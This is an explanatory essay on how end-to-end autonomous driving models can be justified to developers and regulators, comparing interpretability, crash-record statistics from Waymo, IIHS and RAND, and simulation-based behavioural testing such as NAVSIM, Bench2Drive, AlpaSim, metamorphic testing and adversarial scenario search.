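# Justifying the decisions of end-to-end driving models without inspecting their internal reasoning

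## What an end-to-end driving model is and what justifying it would require

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor input, mostly camera video, into a planned path or into steering and acceleration commands. Engineers adjust all its parameters together until its driving comes close to that in the training data or scores well in simulation. Older, modular systems split the task into separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can test each part on its own.

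Over the past few years, much of the industry has moved from modular systems to end-to-end models. Developers report smoother driving and easier expansion to new cities, but they have lost most of the intermediate results that showed, step by step, how a sensor reading became a manoeuvre. Companies that want to deploy such a model still have to justify its decisions, as do the regulators who approve it and crash investigators.

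### One braking decision, two designs

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has shown a clip at more than one conference in which a car ahead of a Tesla loses grip on a slippery highway, spins, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) pointed out that the Tesla was braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car reached the barrier, while that car was still moving out of the Tesla's way.

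Suppose a modular system had done the same. Its perception module would have turned the sensor data into a list of objects, in this case one rotating car 40 metres ahead. Its prediction module would have turned the list into possible futures, say a 60% chance that the car comes to rest at the barrier and a 30% chance that it rebounds into the lane. The planning module would have scored several trajectories (paths and speeds for the next few seconds) on collision risk, discomfort and delay, and the control module would have converted the best-scoring one into brake pressure. These numbers are invented, but a real modular system produces numbers of this kind, and an engineer can check each of them against the recording. The engineer can check whether the car was where the list put it and whether the predictions included the rebound. If the system brakes too late, the engineer can usually find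 out which module went wrong.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe this traceability as the advantage of modular design. They also say that modular design has the drawback that errors in an early module pass to later ones and accumulate.

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk to computer vision researchers, Elluswamy calculates that 30 seconds of history from seven 5-megapixel cameras at a high frame rate comes to about two billion tokens (units of input). From these, the end-to-end model produces two tokens, the next steering value and the next acceleration value. In the highway clip, the acceleration value meant "brake". The model provides no object list, table of futures or table of costs to explain why. Something inside the network may well correspond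 to "that car is going to rebound", but the network may also have braked because the other car's brake lights came on, or because a car at an odd angle tends to go with braking in the training data. Elluswamy takes the clip as evidence that the network models second-order effects. That is possible, but the clip alone cannot rule out the other explanations, because they would all produce the same deceleration.

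Elluswamy grants that the modular approach was easier to debug. Tesla abandoned it anyway, partly because nobody could write down how to weigh one risk against another. Swerving around a deep puddle may mean entering the oncoming lane, and whether that is better than driving through it depends on visibility, traffic and much else. Tesla also objected that the interfaces between modules lose information. A perception module that passes on "car, 40 metres, rotating" discards everything else in the image, including things the planner could have used. The object list is easy to check because it is short, but that also limits the driving, so it is hard to restore the old checks without losing some of that information again.

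### Imitation, scoring and language

The simplest end-to-end models learn by direct imitation, or behaviour cloning. For each recorded situation *s*, the data contain the trajectory *a* that a human driver took. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of L(π_θ(*s*), *a*), where π_θ is the model and L measures how far its trajectory lies from the human one. The formula doesn't include reasons, so a cue that merely accompanies correct driving in the data (a shortcut) reduces the loss as well as the real cause does. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that cloning works well on simple driving tasks but has trouble with complex ones. Developers therefore often add reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and training maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The reward also usually depends on the car's behaviour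 rather than the reasons for it.

Other models receive or generate a large set of possible trajectories and score each one, and the car follows the trajectory with the best score. Some designs split the score into parts such as collision risk, progress and comfort. The scores recover a little of what the modular planner offered, since an engineer can see which trajectories scored lower and by how much. But they come from the same opaque network, so an engineer can't tell from a high collision score what in the scene produced it.

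A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces text and a trajectory. The best-documented family is Alpamayo, from the chip company NVIDIA. In its largest version, according to NVIDIA (2026), a 32-billion-parameter backbone processes the video and writes a short causal explanation, and a second network of 2.3 billion parameters generates a trajectory of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. The second network works from the backbone's internal representation, so testing is needed to establish whether the written explanation determines the trajectory.

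### Where Tesla, Wayve, Waymo and NVIDIA stand

"End-to-end" describes how a model is trained, not its architecture, a point Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo made in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's December 2025 newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Engineers can train several modules together, with the error signal running back through all of them, and still read what passes between them. Much of the public argument between Waymo and Tesla is about how much of this readable structure to keep.

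By its own description, Tesla keeps the least. In a post that Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reproduced in part, Elluswamy wrote that gradients, the quantities by which training adjusts the parameters, flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Engineers can also prompt the same network for other outputs, including vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and answers in plain language. In 2025 Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary and said that only the control actions matter in the car, but in June 2026 described them as something like reasoning traces, which engineers can use to trace a wrong action back to whatever failed. The earlier description is safer to rely on, because a network that can correctly output a pedestrian's position has that information somewhere inside it, but its braking command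 may still have depended on something else. Most of what outsiders know about the network comes from talks of this kind, and Elluswamy told the 2026 audience that the token arithmetic was an illustration, not the exact configuration. The software is on 1.3 million vehicles, and in three Texas cities it drives taxis with nobody at the wheel.

Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, also describes a single network. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued that hybrids of rules and learning often get "the worst of both worlds". But he also said that more data alone will not eliminate hallucinations and that the architecture itself has to be functionally safe. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.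 It might be an independent check or another part of the same network, and the safety argument would be quite different depending on which it is. The question is becoming practical because Wayve promised robotaxi trials with Uber in 2026 and consumer cars from 2027, in a 2026 funding announcement carried by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, trains its model end to end but also has it produce intermediate outputs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions and another, a vision-language model, for unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that generates trajectories. The intermediate outputs include objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which engineers can compare with what was really there. The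 decoder also receives embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than assigned by engineers. A correct object list therefore rules out some explanations of a bad decision, such as the system having missed a cyclist, but doesn't establish what the decoder relied on.

Waymo uses a separate onboard layer, itself AI-based, to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this layer as non-negotiable. Neither post reports how often the layer overrides a plan or lets a bad one through. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His judgement deserves weight because Waymo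 has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, but the company published no comparison to support it and, as Axios observed, the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start.

NVIDIA sells a hybrid system, DRIVE AV, as its production software. According to NVIDIA, it pairs a safety-certified perception and planning stack with an end-to-end one. NVIDIA does not state on its product page which stack prevails when they disagree. The company also gives away Alpamayo, which is closer to a purely end-to-end model, and released the weights of its largest version for commercial use in August 2026.

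### Why the weights are not the reasoning

A researcher who has the weights, which are the network's learned parameters, can rerun any clip, read every number the network computes on the way to its trajectory, and change one of those numbers to see what happens. But the researcher has no guide to what the numbers mean. In a modular system, a field is called "pedestrian" because a programmer named it that. In a trained network, the same information may be spread across thousands of values, each of which also contributes to other things. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, attribute the difficulty to size and abstraction, and contrast such networks with older symbolic programs, whose chains of reasoning people could often read directly.

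Mechanistic understanding would close this gap. It means knowing which internal features and computations produce a model's decisions, and confirming this by changing them and observing the effect. If researchers find a pattern that is active whenever a pedestrian is near, they have found only a correlation. To learn whether the model uses the pattern, they must suppress it and see whether the car still brakes. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into more readable features, are one tool for finding such patterns.

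Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, thinks the demand for interpretability easily becomes unreasonable. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he called it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable down to a single line of code or a single cause. He is right, but mechanistic understanding does not require a single cause. Someone could understand a decision mechanistically by identifying a computation spread over many parts of the network and predicting what altering it would change.

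Outsiders cannot inspect the production models of Tesla, Wayve and Waymo because the companies keep the weights private. NVIDIA has published its Alpamayo models, but these are not the models that run in cars. They run in data centres as teachers, which developers use to train smaller student models that fit a vehicle's computer. NVIDIA expected the first production cars with such students around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The roughly 115,000 hours of driving video used to train the largest Alpamayo model remain private. A university group can therefore study a model closely related to the one in the car, but has to argue separately that its findings apply to both.

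### Four jobs for a justification

According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, developers want transparency to debug, users to know how far to trust the car, regulators to audit and certify, and courts to assign liability. These wishes involve four different jobs, and evidence that is good for one can be useless for another. Someone who has watched a car stop at a thousand red lights can predict with some confidence that it will stop at the next one, but may not know whether it responds to the light or to the cars in front.

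Approval depends mostly on predicting how the model will behave in new situations. The Tesla braked for one spinning car, but that does not establish whether it would brake for a spinning lorry at night in snow. Predicting that requires evidence that extends beyond the cases already seen, and rare events make this hard. Elluswamy remarked that a system can drive safely for a year and then have one failure that ends the programme.

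Explaining a particular decision matters most after harm. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. They propose that investigators use a log that pairs each action with an explanation. Such a log helps only if its explanations are true of the model. For example, a car might brake on a windy day near a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. "It braked for the pedestrian" is a plausible explanation, meaning that people find it convincing. But if the network responded to tree branches shaking behind the pedestrian, a false cue that Elluswamy says training must avoid, then the faithful explanation is "it braked for the branches", because it names what determined the decision. A passenger would probably find this explanation less convincing. An explanation can be both faithful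 and plausible, but how convincing it sounds doesn't show whether it is faithful. Testing that requires removing the pedestrian while keeping the moving branches and everything else the same, then checking whether the car still brakes.

Finding the cause of a failure requires more than the reason behind one decision, because engineers need to know which part of the system or its training to change. In a test that Atakishiyev and colleagues recount, researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla displayed the limit as 85 and accelerated. The displayed number, an intermediate result, indicated that the car had misread the sign. If the researchers had seen only the acceleration, they would also have had to consider the map, the traffic and the speed controller. With an end-to-end model, the cause may also lie in the training data, for example because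 a kind of scene rarely appears there.

Engineers who change a model to fix a fault have to show that the fix worked. Tesla's engineers took a clip in which the car had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, replayed it in simulation with newer software, and saw the car leave more room. This shows an improvement on that clip, but not whether the car now gives pedestrians room in the dark generally, or whether retraining has made something else worse. In a modular system, an engineer can replace the sign reader without changing the planner's code. But retraining an end-to-end model can change any of its parameters, so earlier evidence about its behaviour in other situations may no longer hold.

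## The case for relying on the driving record

One way to justify an end-to-end model is to count its crashes without inspecting the network. On this view, safety means that few people get hurt, so a system that has driven enough miles with few enough crashes belongs on the road whatever happens inside it. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices in the US. In a 2026 statement reported by Smart Cities Dive, he argued that people should judge driverless cars "by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video. The full statement, GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, also objects that people expect machines to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record.

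A crash count includes failures that nobody thought to test for, and outsiders can make one without access to the model's weights. Researchers have long used crash rates to evaluate electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking, as Waymo notes on the page where it publishes its own safety data. But people disagree about how many miles are enough and which system those miles are evidence about.

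### The arithmetic of failure-free miles

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and its developer wants to claim that its death rate is below some benchmark *R*, in deaths per mile. If the true rate were exactly *R*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *R*)^*n*, which for a tiny *R* is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*). A higher true rate would make the run less likely still. To make the claim with confidence *C*, the developer has to drive far enough to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

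*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths at the benchmark rate.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. Human driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer was 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

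The figure has hardly changed since. The death rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A lower death rate takes more miles to beat, so the requirement rises to 294 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation put the full-year rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million.

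This calculation assumes that nobody dies. A death is evidence of a higher rate, and it takes more miles without a death to outweigh it. With one death, the developer needs the chance of seeing *at most one* to fall to 5%, and that chance is e^(−*Rn*)(1 + *Rn*). *Rn* then has to reach 4.74 instead of 3, which at the 2026 rate takes 465 million miles. With two deaths, it takes 617 million. Even a car whose true death rate was a fifth of the human rate would have only about a 55% chance of driving the first 294 million miles without a death.

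Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show a particular improvement. Let *H* be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance that the test detects a real difference, their formula is:

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

Showing that a car is 20% better than humans on deaths would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Showing that it is 5% better would take 215 billion, which the report calls "almost ludicrous". Measuring a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to measure because people report about 70 of them for every death, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement.

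The RAND report concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before launch. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, added that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test". But most of the evidence then arrives after members of the public have shared the road with the system.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

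Waymo has now driven about as far as the 2016 calculation required. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (three instead of 58). These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

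Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals only as error bars, but they can be approximated from the counts. Assuming the benchmark is exact, 183 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of roughly 157 to 212, which puts the reduction at 79% to 85% for injury crashes. The same method gives 85% to 99% for serious crashes. More miles have narrowed the intervals. At 56.7 million miles, ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* gave an interval of 87% to 99% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now counts 15 of these crashes against an expected 404, which is still a 96% reduction, with an interval of roughly 94% to 98%.

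Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for the gap, but a bad benchmark could be, because nobody directly measures how often humans would crash doing the same driving. Waymo starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury figure, because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, whereas companies like Waymo have to report all of theirs to NHTSA.

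Without that last correction, the benchmark would predict about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, but the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag goes off provide another check, because Waymo applies no correction to them and again finds 82% fewer. The matching has gaps. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and its current cities get almost no snow.

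### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers left the human police data unadjusted and instead excluded Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They judged this from the crash narratives that companies had filed from July 2021 to December 2024, and they kept the doubtful cases, which works against Waymo.

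That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

The agreement is weaker for individual cities. On injuries, Waymo reports its largest advantage over humans in San Francisco (90%) and a smaller one in Phoenix (71%), whereas the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% in San Francisco and 81% in Phoenix. Most of the difference comes from the benchmarks. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. The rest is presumably mostly due to geography, since the IIHS team used the whole urbanised area and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets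 its cars use. The studies also cover different periods. The overall advantage holds under both methods, but I would not rely much on a percentage for a single city.

*(The IIHS data also have a weakness that could favour either side: nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones, and there were no mileage figures with which to adjust for that.)*

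Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, so newer cars alone don't explain its advantage.

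About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This explains some of the injury result but not the fall in airbag deployments. A deeper objection is that the comparison uses the average human driver, and that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't by itself make a system "safe". Waymo also acknowledges on its page that its comparison is not meant to settle what level of safety is reasonable.

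### What the record can support about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in "serious injury or worse", a category with three crashes in all, although it leaves a crash unclassified if it cannot get the police report.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 times per 50 million miles. A fleet of average human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

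The reduction in serious injuries is a better reason to expect fewer deaths. It should extend to deaths if driverless crashes are fatal about as often as similarly severe crashes of human-driven cars, but there have been too few deaths to check that. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided most of the collisions, but these are not part of the driving record.

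### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has many more cars on the road than Waymo, but its record is of a different kind. Its published safety figures have long compared the miles between crashes for Teslas with driver assistance switched on to an American average. Critics object to that baseline, and the work behind the Waymo comparisons helps explain why. Crash rates vary so much from place to place that Waymo advises against using any national average. Drivers also choose when to switch the assistance on, and if they do so mostly on highways, where driving is easier, the system will look safer than it is. Newer cars have fewer insurance claims than older ones even with a person driving. Both crash counts also need to use the same definition, because the ratio between them means little if one includes only crashes that deploy an airbag and the other includes every crash reported to police.

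Even with a better baseline, the crash figures would come from cars with a human supervisor. When a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a collision, the model's mistake never enters the crash record. Supervision can also add crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that monitoring is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence about a person and a model driving together, but poor evidence about the model in a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

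Companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government but not miles, and according to IIHS only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. This method doesn't need mileage, but it can't measure crash rates, so two companies with the same mix would look identical even if one's cars crashed ten times as often.

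### Starting again after a software update

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the software and vehicles keep changing, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. This objection applies especially to end-to-end models, because retraining can change any parameter.

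Suppose an analyst is strict about this and counts only miles driven since the last update. In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. The total rose from a little over 220 million at the end of March, as Waymo (2026) reported, to 271 million at the end of June, which is about the same pace. At 4 million a week, and with 95% confidence, the two formulas above give these waiting times:

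| Claim about the new version | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than humans, if none occur | 14 million | under 4 weeks |
| Injury crashes have not doubled since the last version | 18 million | under 5 weeks |
| Injury crashes have not risen by a fifth | 277 million | 69 weeks |
| Fewer deaths than the US average, if none occur | 294 million | 73 weeks |

The first row uses Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The middle two use Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 per million miles, with an 80% chance of detecting the change. A developer with a fleet this size can quickly detect a disastrous update, and can confirm within a month that a new version still beats humans on serious injuries. It can't detect a moderately worse version soon enough to be useful, and it can re-establish the claim about deaths only if it leaves the software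 unchanged for well over a year. With a tenth of the mileage, each check would take ten times as long.

Waymo replies that dividing up the miles reduces statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool versions of a technology such as automatic braking, even across manufacturers. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. That is partly right. Almost a fifth of the miles come from the three months to June 2026, and the 82% figure was the same in March. Earlier studies found reductions of 64% and 55%, and Teoh and colleagues take these and their own result as a sign that Waymo has maintained its safety while the technology changed.

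But pooling the records of different software versions can hide a bad one. If a version doubled the injury rate and stayed on the road for two weeks, it would cause five or six extra injury crashes over the 8 million miles driven in that time. The total would rise from 183 to about 188, well within the margin of error. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo tends to release safe software, but for any particular release, Waymo relies on tests against acceptance criteria before the software goes out.

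An analyst could compromise by counting each mile driven before an update as a fraction of a new mile. If the fraction were half, a clean record of 200 million old miles would replace 100 million new ones. The right fraction is hard to choose because it depends on how much the update changed the car's behaviour, which the analyst cannot learn in advance from a crash count.

### New cities, freeways and other companies

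A driving record also comes from a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Waymo's expansion so far suggests that a record partly carries over to new places. The company added Atlanta to its comparison only in 2026, and counts 87% fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles there. In Austin it counts 84% fewer. The IIHS study had found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes, too few to mean much. None of these cities has a northern winter, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo has yet to enter.

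The driving record is more clearly limited for freeways, because both comparisons exclude them and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate one. The low injury rate on city streets did not predict the incidents at construction closures that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Waymo says those incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so even a count of freeway crashes would have missed them.

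The inference is weakest when it goes from one company's cars to another's. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and in the same regulatory category. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. Waymo's good record in the same city was no evidence about how a Cruise car would handle a person underneath it. Even afterwards, Cruise did not publish the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed to work out its crash rate.

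Waymo argues that its driving record tests its method of deciding when a system is ready, so each good result builds confidence that the same process will work in a new city. That is a fair argument for a company with Waymo's history, as long as the process stays the same and the new city is not too different. A newcomer can't make this argument because it has no driverless miles when it first asks to remove the driver.

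## The case for behavioural tests in simulation

Simulation can supply evidence before a newcomer has any driverless miles. Engineers can run the model through a situation, change one thing and run it again, thousands of times, without endangering anyone. They don't need the weights, because a behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In a simulation of Tesla's highway clip, for example, they could keep the spinning car, switch off its brake lights and see whether the Tesla still brakes as early.

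Simulated driving is also fast. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on about five million hours of simulated driving, using roughly 2,100 hours of graphics-processor time. A hundred real cars driving day and night would need almost six years to cover five million hours. The simulator drew the world in flat colours, and realistic images take far more computing. Engineers can make up for some of that by choosing which situations to test and skipping the uneventful driving that fills nearly all of a real car's time on the road.

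### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, engineers show the model a recording and compare its planned trajectory with the path the human driver took, often by averaging the distance between the two. The test costs little to run and uses real images, but the plan never affects what the camera shows next. Suppose a model's plans drift 20 cm to the right every second. Each frame of the recording puts the car back on the human's path, so the measured error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car to where the model steered it. After five seconds the car is a metre off course, and the model must plan from a view that the human driver never had.

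*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models. UniAD, a much-cited research model, stayed closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-worst closed-loop driving score. The model with the best driving score had an error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven models. The paper also describes an experiment in which a small network matched the best open-loop results of its time using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

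Other researchers have tried to make the easier, open-loop test a better predictor of driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested models in more simulated towns than earlier studies had, and found that open-loop error predicted driving even less well than those studies had reported. It then gave more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain, which raised the correlation between error and driving performance by 13%.

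### How three benchmarks score a model

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, keeps the open-loop set-up but replaces distance from the human path with a safety score. The model plans four seconds ahead from one moment in a recording. NAVSIM then moves the car along that plan on an overhead map, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score in its first version is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

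NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC rewards a safe time gap to other vehicles, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 92%, and a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero. Human drivers score 94.8%. According to *DriveZero* (2026), its largest camera-based model was the first end-to-end model to exceed that score.

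The second version of NAVSIM adds a test of recovery. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) rendered extra camera views in advance from points up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path. The model plans first from the real image and then from these views, and the score gives most weight to the views closest to where the first plan ended. Across 83 planners, this score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against 70% for a score based on one planning step. Those planners received exact object positions instead of images, so the figure may not hold for camera-based models. On the harder scenes in this version of NAVSIM, the best *DriveZero* model scored only 57.1.

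Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA, a simulator with video-game graphics. A model's score on a route is the share it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. A model that finishes the route but hits a vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 42%. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) re-ran eight systems, and the best camera-based one, TFv6, scored 94.5 and finished 86% of routes successfully. But the routes are relatively easy. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), each is about 150 metres long and contains one hazard, and the models had already seen the test environments in training.

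Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's controller, which was meant to steady the car, sometimes overrode the model's steering. In some scenarios, it steered towards the next route point instead in more than half of all frames. When the researchers switched off this override on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of a similar model, VAD, did not change. A baseline that ignored the cameras and followed the route at a constant speed had scored 48.6. For years, people could therefore have compared UniAD's score with VAD's without knowing how much of UniAD's steering came from the controller.

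AlpaSim, a neural simulator from NVIDIA, reconstructs recorded drives as 3D scenes and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the model takes the car. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes the scoring. A model scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres to either side of the human driver's path. Otherwise, its score is its progress relative to the human's, divided by 0.8 and capped at 1. In that paper, Yin and colleagues report an average of 87.3 out of 100 for the larger version of their model and 56.0 for Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's far larger vision-language-action model (VLA).

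Even with a score of 87.3, the model caused a collision or left the road once every 2.8 kilometres. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash, regardless of cause, per 2.4 million kilometres. The two figures count different events, but the gap is a reason not to read a simulator score as a crash rate. A higher average score can also hide an increase in collisions. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a method for choosing among eight candidate trajectories raised Alpamayo 1.5's average AlpaSim score by three to five points, but its collision rate also rose slightly.

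AlpaSim has had scoring errors too. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the page for a public competition, records that the organisers re-evaluated all official results in October 2026 because the software had wrongly failed cars for leaving the corridor. In an earlier release, some scenes could produce violations even when the car followed the recorded human path. Because the simulator is public, competitors could find and report such errors. A regulator who receives only a score from a company's private simulator has no similar protection.

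### Changes that should make no difference

Automatic testing is difficult because nobody can specify a single correct steering angle for every image. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the model's outputs for pairs of inputs. The tester records the output *f*(*x*) for an image *x*, applies a change *T* that should not affect the correct action, such as adding light rain, and records *f*(*T*(*x*)). If the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance ε, the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct answer for either image.

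DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, applied this to steering networks by making alterations to the lighting and weather in road images that were crude by current standards. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a successor, DeepRoad, which used a generative network to make the weather more realistic. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, set to a low strength so that it alters the scene only slightly, but the network under test is still DAVE-2, a nine-layer steering model far simpler than the driving models in robotaxis.

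The method depends on the tester correctly judging what should stay the same. A good driver slows down in heavy rain, so a test that demands the same speed would penalise good driving. A better rule might be that the path should stay the same and the speed should not rise. If an image generator paints over a lane marking while adding rain, it changes the correct action as well. A model can also pass by being consistently wrong, as when it ignores a stop sign in both sunshine and rain.

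### Searching for crashes

Adversarial search looks for failures directly. To test how a driving model responds when another car cuts in ahead, an engineer describes the scenario with a few numbers, such as the gap, the speed difference and the timing, and gives an optimiser a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between the two cars. The optimiser runs a batch of random variants, keeps the most dangerous ones, alters them slightly and runs the new batch. After some rounds, it may get from harmless cut-ins to a crash that random sampling would almost never produce.

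The search may also have found a crash that no driver could have avoided. If another car cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard, a collision reveals little about the model. Engineers therefore limit the search to plausible behaviour, or add a check for whether the model was at fault. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing* describes how Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to separate genuine faults from false alarms in automatically generated scenarios. Another tool, Decictor, makes small changes to a scenario that leave the best path unchanged, then looks for cases where the car no longer takes that path.

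Another approach is to compare several networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepXplore, which searches for inputs on which networks trained for the same task disagree. When their answers are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. However, networks trained on similar data may share a mistake, which the search would then miss.

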